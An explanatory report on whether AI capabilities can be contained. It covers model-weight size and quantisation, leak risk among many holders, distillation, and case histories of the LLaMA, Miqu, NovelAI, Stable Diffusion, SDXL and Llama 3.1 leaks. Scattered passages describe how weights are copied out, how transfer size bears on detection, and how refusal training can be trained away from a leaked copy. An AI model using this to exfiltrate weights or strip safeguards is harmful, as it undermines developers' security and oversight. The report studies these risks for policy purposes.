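# Leaked and stolen AI model weights: what they show about whether AI capabilities can be contained

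## What are model weights, and what would it mean to contain them?

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple, connected processing units. Each weight sets the strength of one connection. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights, sometimes more than a trillion. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.

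Some developers publish that file for anyone to download, and their models are called open-weight. Others keep the file private and offer the model only through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's computers. These closed models include most frontier models, meaning those that match or exceed the most capable of their time. A closed model stays closed only as long as nobody copies the file. Weights have leaked before, as those of Meta's LLaMA language model did in 2023, and AI companies have reported a number of break-ins. These cases are some of the only hard evidence on whether anyone can keep an AI capability from spreading.

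### What a copy is worth

Training starts with weights set to more or less random numbers. An algorithm feeds the network an example, measures the error in its output, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. This changes the same weights, so a person with the file can train the refusals back out. The developer's other protections, such as input and output filters, monitoring and account bans, run on the developer's servers and are not part of the file.

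A report on protecting weights by the research organisation RAND (2024) explained why they need guarding. Reproducing a frontier model takes computing power, training data and a long list of algorithmic improvements, but a thief who has copied the weights needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power for inference, which means running the finished model. The architecture is the blueprint of layers and connections that the weights fit into. It is a small piece of information that many employees know, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights anyway.

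The gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it is very large. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models process). At half a cent, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 12 trillion words. Training has since become more expensive. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the hardware and energy cost of the final training run for frontier models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

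Even those figures understate what it takes to produce the weights, because the final training run follows a long period of experiments, most of which never become a product. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, roughly a tenth of it on the final runs of models it released. For two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were about 12% and 23%. Someone who copies the finished weights benefits from the experiments without paying for them.

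But the file contains no training data, training code or record of the experiments that failed, so a thief can run and modify the model without learning how to build the next one. Denain and Wu also point out that if most of the money goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns this by other means may match the result for a fraction of the original cost without stealing anything.

### How big the file is, and why nobody can call it back

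The size of the file is the number of parameters (for practical purposes, the number of weights) multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. Developers commonly store a weight in 16 bits, or two bytes. At two bytes each, the 65 billion parameters of the largest LLaMA model take up 130 gigabytes.

Quantisation makes the file smaller by storing each weight with fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values and a 4-bit number only 16, so quantisation is a form of rounding, and the model loses some quality. What it gains is portability: at four bits, or half a byte, the 65 billion parameters come to about 33 gigabytes. (Real 4-bit files run slightly larger, because groups of weights share a scaling factor that the file also has to hold.)

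| Bits per weight | 65 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 130 GB | 2,000 GB |
| 8 | 65 GB | 1,000 GB |
| 4 | about 33 GB | 500 GB |

A model's weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it, so their size determines who can use a copy as well as how long it takes to transfer. The 130-gigabyte version needs data-centre hardware or something close to it, while the 33-gigabyte version fits across two gaming graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each. At one gigabit per second, transferring 130 gigabytes takes about 17 minutes and two terabytes takes roughly four and a half hours. RAND treated the size of frontier models, which it put in the terabytes, as an advantage for defenders, since a very large transfer is easier to notice or block. Quantisation reduces that advantage, but only if an intruder compresses the file before moving it out or finds a version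 that the developer has already compressed.

Once a copy of the weights is out, the developer has no remedy that works everywhere. Unlike a stolen password, which a company can change, stolen weights keep working whatever the developer does to its own copy. Bengio and colleagues note that hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but a motivated person can still find it wherever someone has stored or re-uploaded it. The developer also can't fix a flaw in copies it does not control. With a closed model, it can change the model for every user at once, suspend an account or withdraw the model altogether.

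### Who has the file

Bengio and colleagues sort access to models into seven levels according to what a user may do, from no contact at all, through apps and APIs, to free use of the weights, data and code. For containment, it matters more who holds the file. The first four levels are the same in this respect, because the developer keeps the weights whether a person chats with the model through an app or a company customises it through an API. In the last three, the public has the weights. Several arrangements fall between sole possession by the developer and public release, and the numbers of holders in this table are only rough orders of magnitude.

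| Who holds the weights | Typical case | Number of holders | What control the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer only | A chatbot or API | One company, plus any cloud provider it rents from | Monitoring, fixes, bans, withdrawal |
| On-premises customers | A bank or ministry that runs the model on its own machines | A handful to hundreds | A contract |
| Approved researchers | Academics who apply for a copy and accept a licence | Hundreds to thousands | Choice of applicants, a licence |
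| Users' devices | A small model built into a phone | Millions | Updates, and whatever locks the device has |
| The public | An open-weight release | No limit | Practically none |

The number of holders matters so much because containment fails if even one of them lets the file out. If each holder independently has a 0.1% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one of *n* holders does is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 10% for a hundred holders and 63% for a thousand. The 0.1% is invented, and real holders are neither equally careful nor independent (a single developer may have hundreds of employees and contractors with some route to the weights). But the risk grows with the number of holders in the same way whatever the exact figure, so giving a model to a thousand trustworthy people is much riskier than the trustworthiness of any one of them would suggest.

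"Developer only" therefore describes a legal arrangement better than a physical one. A popular closed model runs on many machines at once and has to be reachable online at all hours, which, as RAND observes, limits how far a company can isolate it. More hopefully, RAND also points out that very few people need to read the whole file. Most work with a model only requires sending it inputs and getting outputs back, so a company can put the weights behind interfaces that resist copying and reduce the number of people who could steal them.

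### Four ways for a capability to escape

People use "leak" for nearly everything that can go wrong here, and the word hides differences that matter.

- A leak is the spread of weights by someone who had been given access to them, such as a researcher with an approved copy who posts it online.
- Theft is the copying of weights by someone with no right of access, or by an insider on behalf of another party.
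- Unauthorised use is the running of a restricted model on its developer's or a partner's systems without permission. The intruder never obtains the file, so the developer can end the matter by closing the door.
- Distillation is the training of one model on another's outputs, which transfers capability without the weights.

The number of incidents depends on whether leaks are counted along with thefts. In 2024, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day had leaked and could not be recalled. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. These findings are compatible because RAND was counting leaks by people who had access to the weights, while Bengio and colleagues were looking for theft by people without access.

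Distillation belongs in the list even though it doesn't involve copying a file. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by state-of-the-art ones. It also happens at industrial scale. Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its models. Distillation needs an existing "teacher" model to imitate, so it cannot by itself push past the best model available. Containing a model's capabilities requires securing its weights, but even if a company did that perfectly, a competitor could still use distillation to reproduce a good part of what the model can do.

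### Which capability, kept from whom, for how long

Containing a capability means keeping it from certain actors for a certain time, so the question "can AI be contained?" has no answer until someone specifies the capability, the actors, and the length of time.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes the frontier, meaning whatever the best models can do at the moment, from a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. The frontier gets more expensive to reach every year, so few organisations can reach it, while any fixed level gets cheaper. Toner writes that a task that demands a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. A policy that keeps a handful of companies in the lead may therefore do nothing, in the longer run, to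 stop a given dangerous capability from becoming widely available.

The second blank separates events that look alike. If a foreign intelligence service steals a model and keeps the file to itself, containment has failed against that state but still holds against every criminal gang and hobbyist. If a researcher posts the same file on a public forum, containment has failed against all of them. The public posting may take much less skill, but it is the worse outcome for anyone worried about terrorists. For someone worried about military rivalry between states, the theft may be just as bad.

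As for time, the useful yardstick is how long the public would have waited anyway. Bengio and colleagues put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. For hacking skills in particular, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gave a lag of six to seven months in October 2026. If the weights of a top closed model had reached the public on the day of its launch that autumn, the leak would have brought forward the general availability of its hacking skills by around half a year. Had they got out a year after launch, it would have brought forward little or nothing. These are averages on test scores, and they hold only while open-weight developers keep publishing at their present pace. (If governments stopped them from publishing, each leak would cost more time, because there would be less coming along behind it.)

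There are two competing strategies for using that time. Nonproliferation limits how many actors obtain a dangerous capability. Its tools include export controls, licences to build or distribute powerful models, and bans on open weights, according to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who criticise the strategy. They prefer resilience, which prepares society to withstand misuse once a capability has spread, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA or helping hospitals and power companies find security flaws in their software. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) urges a similar approach as a complement to limits on diffusion, on the grounds that such limits get harder to maintain as the number of developers grows.

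Supporters and critics of nonproliferation both cite leaks. Supporters argue that because a leak can't be reversed, weights should be guarded more closely and shared with fewer people. Locking down the weights of dangerous models is one of three pillars in the version of the strategy that Toner criticises, along with tracking advanced chips and building safeguards into models. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a defence that one leaked file can defeat is brittle. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they add that restriction may gain no more than a few months. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available and call resilience the most neglected defence. Toner agrees with parts of both views. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an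 "adaptation buffer", and she supports limited efforts to lengthen it, provided that people use the extra time to prepare.

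## How did Meta's LLaMA weights get out, and what did Meta do?

Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and gave copies to outside researchers. About a week later, one of those copies ended up on a public message board, and anyone could download it. As far as anyone outside Meta can tell, there was no break-in.

### A model for researchers only

Meta's AI researchers were used to publishing their models outright, but they restricted LLaMA because the previous release had gone badly. In November 2022, Meta released Galactica, a language model trained on scientific texts. Scientists soon caught it citing papers that did not exist, including one on the benefits of eating crushed glass, and Meta shut it down after three days. *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024) reports that when someone asked Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief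 AI scientist, why LLaMA came with restrictions, he replied that last time "people threw vitriol at our face".

In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta offered the weights only to people who applied, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. It would decide case by case on applications from academics, industry laboratories and people in government or civil society. Meta said these conditions were meant "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". But it also wanted researchers to have the weights, arguing that restricted access to large models was holding back work on bias, toxicity and misinformation.

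The models came in four sizes. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) reported in *LLaMA* that the second smallest beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of the parameters. They also reported that the largest was competitive with Chinchilla and PaLM, unreleased models from DeepMind and Google, though it trailed both on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

| Model | Parameters | File size at 16 bits | MMLU score |
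|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 6.7 billion | 13 GB | 35.1% |
| LLaMA 13B | 13 billion | 26 GB | 46.9% |
| LLaMA 33B | 32.5 billion | 65 GB | 57.8% |
| LLaMA 65B | 65.2 billion | 130 GB | 63.4% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | closed | 43.9% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | closed | 67.5% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | closed | 69.3% |

LLaMA was close to the best models with published scores, although OpenAI's GPT-4 surpassed them in mid-March. It was also a "raw" model. Unlike ChatGPT, it had not been trained to hold a conversation, so new users had to coax useful answers out of it.

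### How the files reached the public

Successful applicants received a link to download the complete weights to their own machines. Within days, a user called "llamanon" posted a torrent of the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Most accounts, including The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*, date the post to Friday 3 March, but Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* puts it on Thursday evening, Indian time. A torrent lets people download a file in pieces from one another, so anyone with a copy can supply it and there is no central server to switch off.

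Meta kept LLaMA's code on GitHub, a site for sharing software, where any user can propose a change to a public project by filing a "pull request". Someone then filed one suggesting that Meta add the torrent link to LLaMA's official instructions, under the title "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently". The request also included the link to Meta's application form, which Analytics India Magazine took as a dig at the whole process.

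Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who goes by shawwn on GitHub, wrote an account of what he did over the following weekend. He started downloading the torrent and found that it would take more than 16 hours. Among the files that had already arrived, he found the leaker's personal download link, which still worked and pointed to Meta's own servers. He used it to fetch the weights far faster than the torrent could supply them, then told everyone about it.

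Meta shut off the link within about two hours. At around two in the morning, Presser spent 90 minutes copying everything to a commercial storage service that doesn't charge for downloads. According to his notes on the download, the four models totaled 235 gigabytes, as expected at two bytes per weight, and a rented server could download them in under two hours.

This was the one moment at which Meta still had a switch to flip. It flipped it quickly, and the interruption lasted about an hour and a half. (The torrent kept running throughout.)

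Presser put the rental price of an A100, the type of chip on which Meta trained LLaMA, at about $2 an hour. Touvron and colleagues used 2,048 of those chips for about 21 days to train the largest model. At Presser's price, the final run alone would have cost roughly $2 million, and people were getting the resulting model for free. One user he quoted was running it, quantised to eight bits, on a single A100 for $1.50 an hour.

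The leaked files were almost certainly real. Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer who compared them with the version Meta distributed, told The Verge that they matched.

### Who leaked it

Nobody has publicly identified llamanon. The best clue is the leftover link, which ties the files to Meta's application process rather than to an intruder on Meta's network. Presser thought the leaker was an approved applicant, not a Meta employee, and expected that Meta could find the person by checking the link against the ones it had issued.

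That is plausible, but it would identify the person Meta sent the link to, who may not have posted the torrent. The link worked for anyone who had it, as Presser had just shown, so the recipient could have passed it to someone else. It is not public whether Meta ever did the check or took action against anyone.

Meta refused to answer The Verge's questions about where the leak came from. It gave its fullest statement to Vice for *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. A spokesperson did not deny the leak, acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", and defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. "Circumvent" could mean that somebody lied on the application form, or that a researcher who had applied honestly shared the file after being approved. Stricter vetting might catch a liar, but it does much less to stop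 a real academic who believes that everyone should have the model.

### Why the arrangement was weak

Every approved applicant received a full copy of LLaMA, so the weights would stay secret only if every recipient was careful and willing to protect them. The licence restricted what recipients could do, and the personal links gave Meta a chance of tracing a leaker. These measures can deter copying but can't prevent it, and they don't deter a leaker who expects no punishment or forgets to delete the link.

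The New York Times (2023) reported that Meta released LLaMA to 4,000 outside researchers and soon had more than 100,000 requests. If each holder independently had a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights per year, the invented figure used earlier, the chance of at least one leak among 4,000 holders would be about 98% within a year but only about 7% within the first week. LLaMA leaked after about a week. This may have been bad luck, but it seems more likely that these holders were more prone to leak than the invented figure assumes, or that the temptation is greatest in the first days, when many people want the file and few have it.

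It is unclear how carefully Meta chose the 4,000. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed to numerous Reddit comments in which users said Meta granted access without asking many questions. Anonymous comments are weak evidence, but Meta would have struggled to examine thousands of applicants closely in a few days.

Meta told Vice that it had shared earlier language models in the same way, and Vice described LLaMA as the first proprietary model from a major technology company to leak to the public, so the method had apparently worked before. It probably failed this time partly because ChatGPT had come out three months earlier, and many more people now wanted a language model of their own.

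Meta could have kept the weights and let researchers query the model through an API or run experiments on its servers. Either option would have avoided the main weakness of the release, which was that outsiders held copies. But researchers generally need the weights to study how a model works inside or to retrain it, so either option would also have defeated much of the release's purpose. As a compromise, Meta could have given full copies to a few dozen groups and API access to everyone else, which would have made a leak much less likely, though still possible.

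### What the takedowns achieved

Meta began sending takedown requests on Monday 6 March. The first went to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, where users had already uploaded copies. The site's staff posted a public notice, which survives in *Legal issue(s)* under the name osanseviero. They wrote that Meta had called the upload an unauthorised distribution of its property, and they invited both sides to discuss it in the open. Hugging Face took the copies down, and its chief executive, Clement Delangue, warned users against uploading the weights.

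Meta's notice to GitHub (2023), dated 20 March, then demanded that GitHub remove Presser's project on copyright grounds. Meta alleged that most of the project's forks, which are copies made by other users, infringed in the same way, so GitHub applied the notice to all 403.

The 403 repositories GitHub removed held only a short script with instructions for fetching the weights from somewhere else. The removal came more than two weeks after the leak, and GitHub could not take down the torrent that Presser's notes also pointed to. Presser had predicted in those notes that "the torrent isn't going anywhere."

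The removals did not last even on Hugging Face. The user Neko-Institute-of-Science posted a converted copy of the smallest model on a page titled *LLaMA-7B-HF*, along with a torrent link for all four sizes. The page was still up in November 2024, when Meta had been giving away better models for over a year and presumably had little reason to care.

The takedowns had some effect, mostly on people with something to lose. A company could hardly build a product on files whose owner was sending copyright notices, and Presser himself warned that anyone who charged for access should expect to hear from Meta's lawyers. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, by the education company DeepLearning.AI, Stanford University researchers who had built a chatbot called Alpaca from LLaMA withheld its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. Zuckerberg later said that people had widely respected the ban on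 commercial use. He had an interest in saying so, but the claim is consistent with the legal risk that companies faced.

The result was close to the opposite of what Meta wanted from its restrictions. Chris Meserole, then at the Brookings Institution, argued at the time in CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* that the model was still relatively closed to the general public but "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out". Copyright notices don't stop the people a rule against misuse is meant to stop, because those people ignore them.

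### Questions from the Senate

On 6 June 2023, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Zuckerberg as the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023). They put "leak" in quotation marks and wrote that the full model had appeared online "regrettably, but predictably", and that Meta should have known this would happen because the protections were thin. They conceded that access to a full model allows research and testing that a closed system does not, but thought that, for the time being, a developer could respond to abuse better if it still controlled the model.

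The letter ended with nine numbered questions, due for an answer by 15 June. Several concerned the release itself:

- How many researchers did Meta approve, and by what criteria?
- What safeguards did it put in place against public distribution, and did it assess the risk beforehand?
- Had it considered offering an API or a restricted environment on its own servers instead?
- What had it done since the leak to track the model's spread and misuse, and had it changed its policies?

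Others asked when Meta thinks a model too capable to release, and whether it had trained LLaMA on its users' personal data.

Meta does not appear to have published a reply, which is a pity, because the first two questions were good and only Meta could answer them with authority. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, but told a company meeting that week that Meta remained committed to an open approach to AI research. The figure of 4,000 researchers comes from newspaper reporting six months later.

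Some experts thought the senators were exaggerating the risk. Christopher Manning, director of the Stanford AI Lab, told VentureBeat that LLaMA was smaller and less capable than the largest closed models and that its release was not an unacceptable risk. He added that the release had made little difference, since an institute backed by the United Arab Emirates government had by then published Falcon, a better model with 40 billion parameters. If he was right about Falcon, the leak gave the public access to a model of this class about three months earlier.

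### Did the leak lead Meta to publish Llama 2?

Meta released the next version, Llama 2, on 18 July 2023, free for research and commercial use (Confino, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source*). The licence shut out companies with more than 700 million monthly users, but almost everyone else could get the weights. Meta did not release the training data.

Accounts from inside Meta conflict on whether the leak led the company to drop its restrictions on access to the weights. Llama 2 came out after the leak, but the timing alone doesn't show that the leak caused its release. If it did, the leak did far more to spread AI capabilities than the loss of one model would suggest, because Meta went on publishing the weights of its Llama models until 2025.

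The best evidence for a connection comes from LeCun. He told Goldman that the demand for the leaked model surprised Meta's leaders. People wrote to him, Zuckerberg and the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, and some told them "You have to open-source that stuff". According to Goldman, these messages led to weekly calls in which the leaders debated whether to open the next release. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, also seems to have regarded the restricted release as a failure. He said the attempt to limit access to LLaMA "felt a bit like Swiss cheese".

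However, some people at Meta wanted to publish its work openly long before the leak. When Zuckerberg recruited LeCun in 2013, LeCun's first question was whether the company would open-source its work. The New York Times reported that the Paris researchers who built LLaMA, first called Genesis, wanted to release it openly from the start, but Meta's legal and policy teams pushed back. On the day Meta announced LLaMA, a week before the leak, Zuckerberg wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2023) that Meta was "committed to this open model of research". On this account, the restrictions on the first LLaMA were an exception to Meta's usual practice, which it returned to with Llama 2.

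(One piece of evidence on this side is weaker than it looks. The New York Times describes Zuckerberg telling LeCun, early in 2023, that he had come round to his view. But LeCun's advice that day was that Meta should match OpenAI's technology and build an AI assistant. The anecdote does not show that Zuckerberg had already settled on publishing the weights.)

Meta also had commercial reasons for openness that did not depend on the leak. It was behind OpenAI, and LeCun had long argued that outside developers would improve an open model faster than Meta could alone. Zuckerberg had been frustrated for years by the rules that Apple and Google set for apps on their phones, and in 2024 he said that one reason for openness was to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system. Meta had also received requests for LLaMA from 100,000 people. Publicity from the leak probably increased that number, but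 Meta would have noticed the interest without it.

The leak also gave Meta a reason to be less open. Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, had warned Zuckerberg that an open approach could attract regulators, and within about three months of the leak two senators were demanding explanations. A more cautious company could have put its next model behind an API, as the senators suggested. In June, The Decoder's *Meta is a leader in open-source AI* still reported that it was unclear whether LLaMA's successor would be open.

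The leak probably helped the people who already wanted to publish. It proved there was demand and made another half-closed release look pointless. Nobody has shown whether Meta would have published Llama 2 without it. LeCun comes closest to saying that the leak mattered, but he was on the winning side of the argument and was looking back more than a year later. Even he says that Zuckerberg made the final decision, and the reason Zuckerberg gave when he announced it was that a more open ecosystem would unlock more progress.

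## Which other model weights have leaked, and by what route?

LLaMA leaked from copies that Meta had already given out, so nobody needed to break in. Many of the other known leaks also began with a copy the developer had given to someone else, whether a customer, a researcher or the owner of an ordinary laptop. At least one leak came from a break-in, and a few companies have published files by accident.

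### Miqu, a customer's copy

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a language model, miqu-1-70b, to Hugging Face with almost no information about it. The same day, someone posted the link on 4chan, where, VentureBeat reported, people began to notice it. The model had 70 billion parameters, and the files were quantised. At four bits per weight, a model of that size takes up about 35 gigabytes and would fit on a cheap memory stick.

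Users guessed the origin from two clues. The page stated that the model expected prompts in the format of Mistral, a Paris company known for its open-weight models. The other clue was the name. Second State, a company that makes software for running models, explained at the time that "mi" could stand for Mistral and "qu" for quantised. That pointed to a leak of Mistral Medium, the company's strongest model, which it did not publish. Some people suspected that Mistral had done it on purpose. (It had first released its open-weight Mixtral model as a torrent, so a mysterious upload would not have been out of character.)

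Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed in a post on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked copy of "an old model we trained and distributed quite openly". Slashdot carried the post on 31 January in *Mistral Confirms New Open Source AI Model Nearing GPT-4 Performance* (2024). Mensch said Mistral had retrained Meta's Llama 2 as soon as it had access to its full computing cluster, so that it could start work quickly with a few selected customers. It finished the training on the day it released Mistral 7B, its first model, in September 2023, which made the leaked model about four months old. Mensch did not say that the model was Mistral Medium.

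Miqu was still very good for a model anyone could download. TechBriefly (2024) quoted a user who ran it on EQ-Bench, which tests how well a model judges the emotions of characters in a dialogue. It scored 83.5, higher than every other language model except GPT-4. Smol AI's *Miqu confirmed to be an early Mistral-medium checkpoint* gave 84.5 on the same test. On MT-Bench, which tests conversation, Second State reported a score just behind Mistral Medium's. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* described early tests in which Miqu mostly equalled or beat Mixtral.

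Hobbyists made these measurements within days, and the comparison with GPT-4 depended heavily on one unusual test. Smol AI reported that Miqu scored 74% on MMLU, a broad exam. The largest LLaMA had scored 63.4%, and OpenAI had reported 86.4% for GPT-4 almost a year earlier. Miqu was probably among the best downloadable models of its day, but it was not at the frontier.

### What the watermark did

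A watermark is a hidden pattern, in a model's weights or in the text it writes, that lets the owner recognise a copy. If each customer's copy has a different pattern, the owner can also tell whose copy leaked. Mensch did not say which kind Mistral had used or how it worked.

He knew within about three days that the source was a customer's employee. He may have learned this from the watermark. Mistral had given the model to only "a few selected customers", so the company could also have found out by asking them, or the customer could have come forward. Mistral did not name the customer, and it is not public whether the customer or its employee faced any penalty.

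The watermark could not stop people from using the model. In *Might consider attribution*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, one user asked whether the leaker had quantised the files to remove the watermark. Another replied that Mistral had given its partners a quantised version, and that the leaked files were that version. If so, the employee who leaked the files did not try to hide where they came from, and either did not know about the watermark or did not care.

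Giving customers only the compressed version was arguably the more useful precaution, since the full-precision original never got out. One user asked Mensch to release "the whole thing now that the cat is out of the bag", which suggests that people thought the original was still worth having. But users soon converted the leaked files back to 16 bits per weight, the format that most training software expects. This does not recover the precision lost to rounding, but it makes the model much easier to train further.

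One of them did so and published the result as *Senku 70B Full GGUF*, with a reported EQ-Bench score of 84.89. That is 0.4 or 1.4 points above Miqu, depending on which of Miqu's two scores is right, so the extra training may have added very little. Still, the release shows that a leaked, quantised and watermarked model was good enough to build on. Nobody outside Mistral can say whether the watermark survived the conversion.

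### Why Mistral left the files up

Meta had responded to its leak with copyright notices. Mensch instead proposed an edit to the Hugging Face page, suggesting that the uploader "might consider attribution". The Decoder reported that Mistral appeared to have no plans to get the files removed.

Mistral does not seem to have given a reason, but several are easy to see. The model was old, and Mensch said the company had made good progress since. The leak was also good publicity. VentureBeat took his closing words, "stay tuned", as a hint that Mistral was about to match or even beat GPT-4. And much of Mistral's reputation depended on the same hobbyists and developers who were now enjoying the leak, so threatening them with legal action would have lost it some goodwill.

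Removing the files probably wouldn't have worked anyway. In *Ethical issue(s)*, another discussion on the model's page, a user asked Hugging Face to take them down, arguing that leaving them up would discourage companies from contributing to the site. Others replied that they would re-upload the model or put it on a torrent. One claimed that Llama 2 "wouldn't exist without the unauthorized leak of LLaMA 1", but no one has established this, as the dispute over Meta's motives shows.

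Mistral kept giving weights to customers after the Miqu leak. When it launched Mistral Medium 3 in May 2025, it kept the model closed but let customers run it on their own machines, with as few as four graphics processors. In *Medium is the new large*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) found this option more interesting than the model's price. Mistral claimed scores similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the file was more valuable than Miqu. The company was again relying on its customers' employees to keep it safe. Presumably it judged that the customers who want a model on their own premises are worth the risk of another leak.

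### NovelAI, a break-in

The clearest theft of weights was that of NovelAI's image model, more than a year before the Miqu leak. NovelAI is a subscription service for writing stories and generating pictures, run by a small American company, Anlatan. The model was an adaptation of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI had released to the public in August 2022. Anlatan had trained it further for anime-style art and kept the result private.

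In May 2023, an anonymous Hugging Face user posted a notice in Japanese saying that an intruder had broken into Anlatan's GitHub account and "secondary repositories" on 6 October 2022, and that the company's trained models had leaked (stopleakedmodel, 2023). The post is weak evidence by itself, but a takedown notice from Anlatan to GitHub, dated 30 November 2022, supports its main point. In that notice, Anlatan (2022) declared under penalty of perjury that a project on the site was linking to its "leaked proprietary software", and said this was the second time it had caught the same user distributing "our model and development code".

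The project was a version of NovelAI that would run on graphics cards with little memory. Anlatan listed 23 copies by other users. Sixteen of these still had "NovelAI" in their names, while the original and the other seven used "ImageAI", so the original's owner had probably renamed it to attract less attention. The notice came almost eight weeks after the break-in, and GitHub first gave some or all of the owners a chance to make changes, as it often does. By then, anybody who wanted the model had had plenty of time to get it.

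The stolen file was tiny compared with a typical language model. Stable Diffusion had roughly 890 million parameters, and further training doesn't change that number, so the main part of the model takes up less than two gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. A fast connection can transfer that in about 15 seconds. Someone watching for unusually large transfers, which RAND hoped would expose a thief at a frontier company, would not have noticed this one.

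The NovelAI theft seems to contradict the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found no confirmed public case of weight theft. The report may have left it out because nobody has independently confirmed how the intruder got in. A simpler explanation is that the finding was about very expensive closed models and NovelAI was not considered. The intruder took a small firm's improvements to a model that anyone could already download. The theft shows that people will steal weights when they can and then give them away, but it is little evidence of whether a thief could get through the defences of a company like OpenAI or Google.

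### Models that got out shortly before release

Stable Diffusion itself had reached the public early. In August 2022, Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* let researchers with approved access download the weights from Hugging Face and promised a public release "soon". Before that release, the model appeared on 4chan, where users made pornographic fakes of celebrities with it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, which relies on one report by the news site TechCrunch, dates the episode to 17 August. ActuIA, a French publication on AI, also reports the early leak.

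*Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (Willison, 2022) dates the public release to 22 August. If the database has the date right, the leak gave people the model about five days early. It gave them nothing else that they would have lacked after the release. The official package included a filter that blocked offensive images, but ActuIA notes that users could switch it off, as one would expect of software that runs on their own computers.

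Stability AI's next major image model, SDXL 0.9, leaked in much the same way. In late June 2023, the company offered the weights under a non-commercial licence to researchers who applied with an academic email address, and planned an open release for mid-July. By 7 July, copies were circulating as torrents. The model could run on an ordinary gaming computer.

Civitai (2023), a site where people share image models, logged the following days. Stability AI had quietly opened the official download to everyone by 9 July. By 11 July it required an application again, but it accepted every applicant. Civitai also had a copy of the model, but said it would keep it locked until Stability AI gave permission. It also warned that malicious files were circulating under the name SDXL. Older formats for storing weights can contain code that runs when a user opens the file, so downloading a leaked model from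 a stranger was risky.

Stability AI asked Hugging Face to remove unauthorised copies. A member of the site's staff, multimodalart, passed on the request to a user who had uploaded the model along with several others, and the user deleted the SDXL folder. The open release was days away, so the request can't have protected much. Perhaps the company wanted people to download the finished version, or wanted to preserve the principle that it decides when its models come out.

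Llama 3.1 405B was the most capable model in this group, and its leak came the shortest time before the official release. GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* reported that the files had appeared on 4chan just before Meta released the model on 23 July 2024, after an apparently accidental exposure on Hugging Face. The files totaled almost 820 gigabytes, which is about right for 405 billion parameters at two bytes each and makes it more likely that this was the real model.

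Llama 3.1 405B, which someone leaked before Meta released it, was a frontier model. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* ranks the model second of the 67 that Epoch was tracking at the time of release, level with GPT-4o and slightly behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the download would have taken about 18 hours on a home connection of 100 megabits per second, so many of the people who started it would have gained little over waiting for Meta's release. Hardly any of them could have run the model at full precision, since it needs more memory than a single server has with eight of the 80-gigabyte chips then common in data centres.

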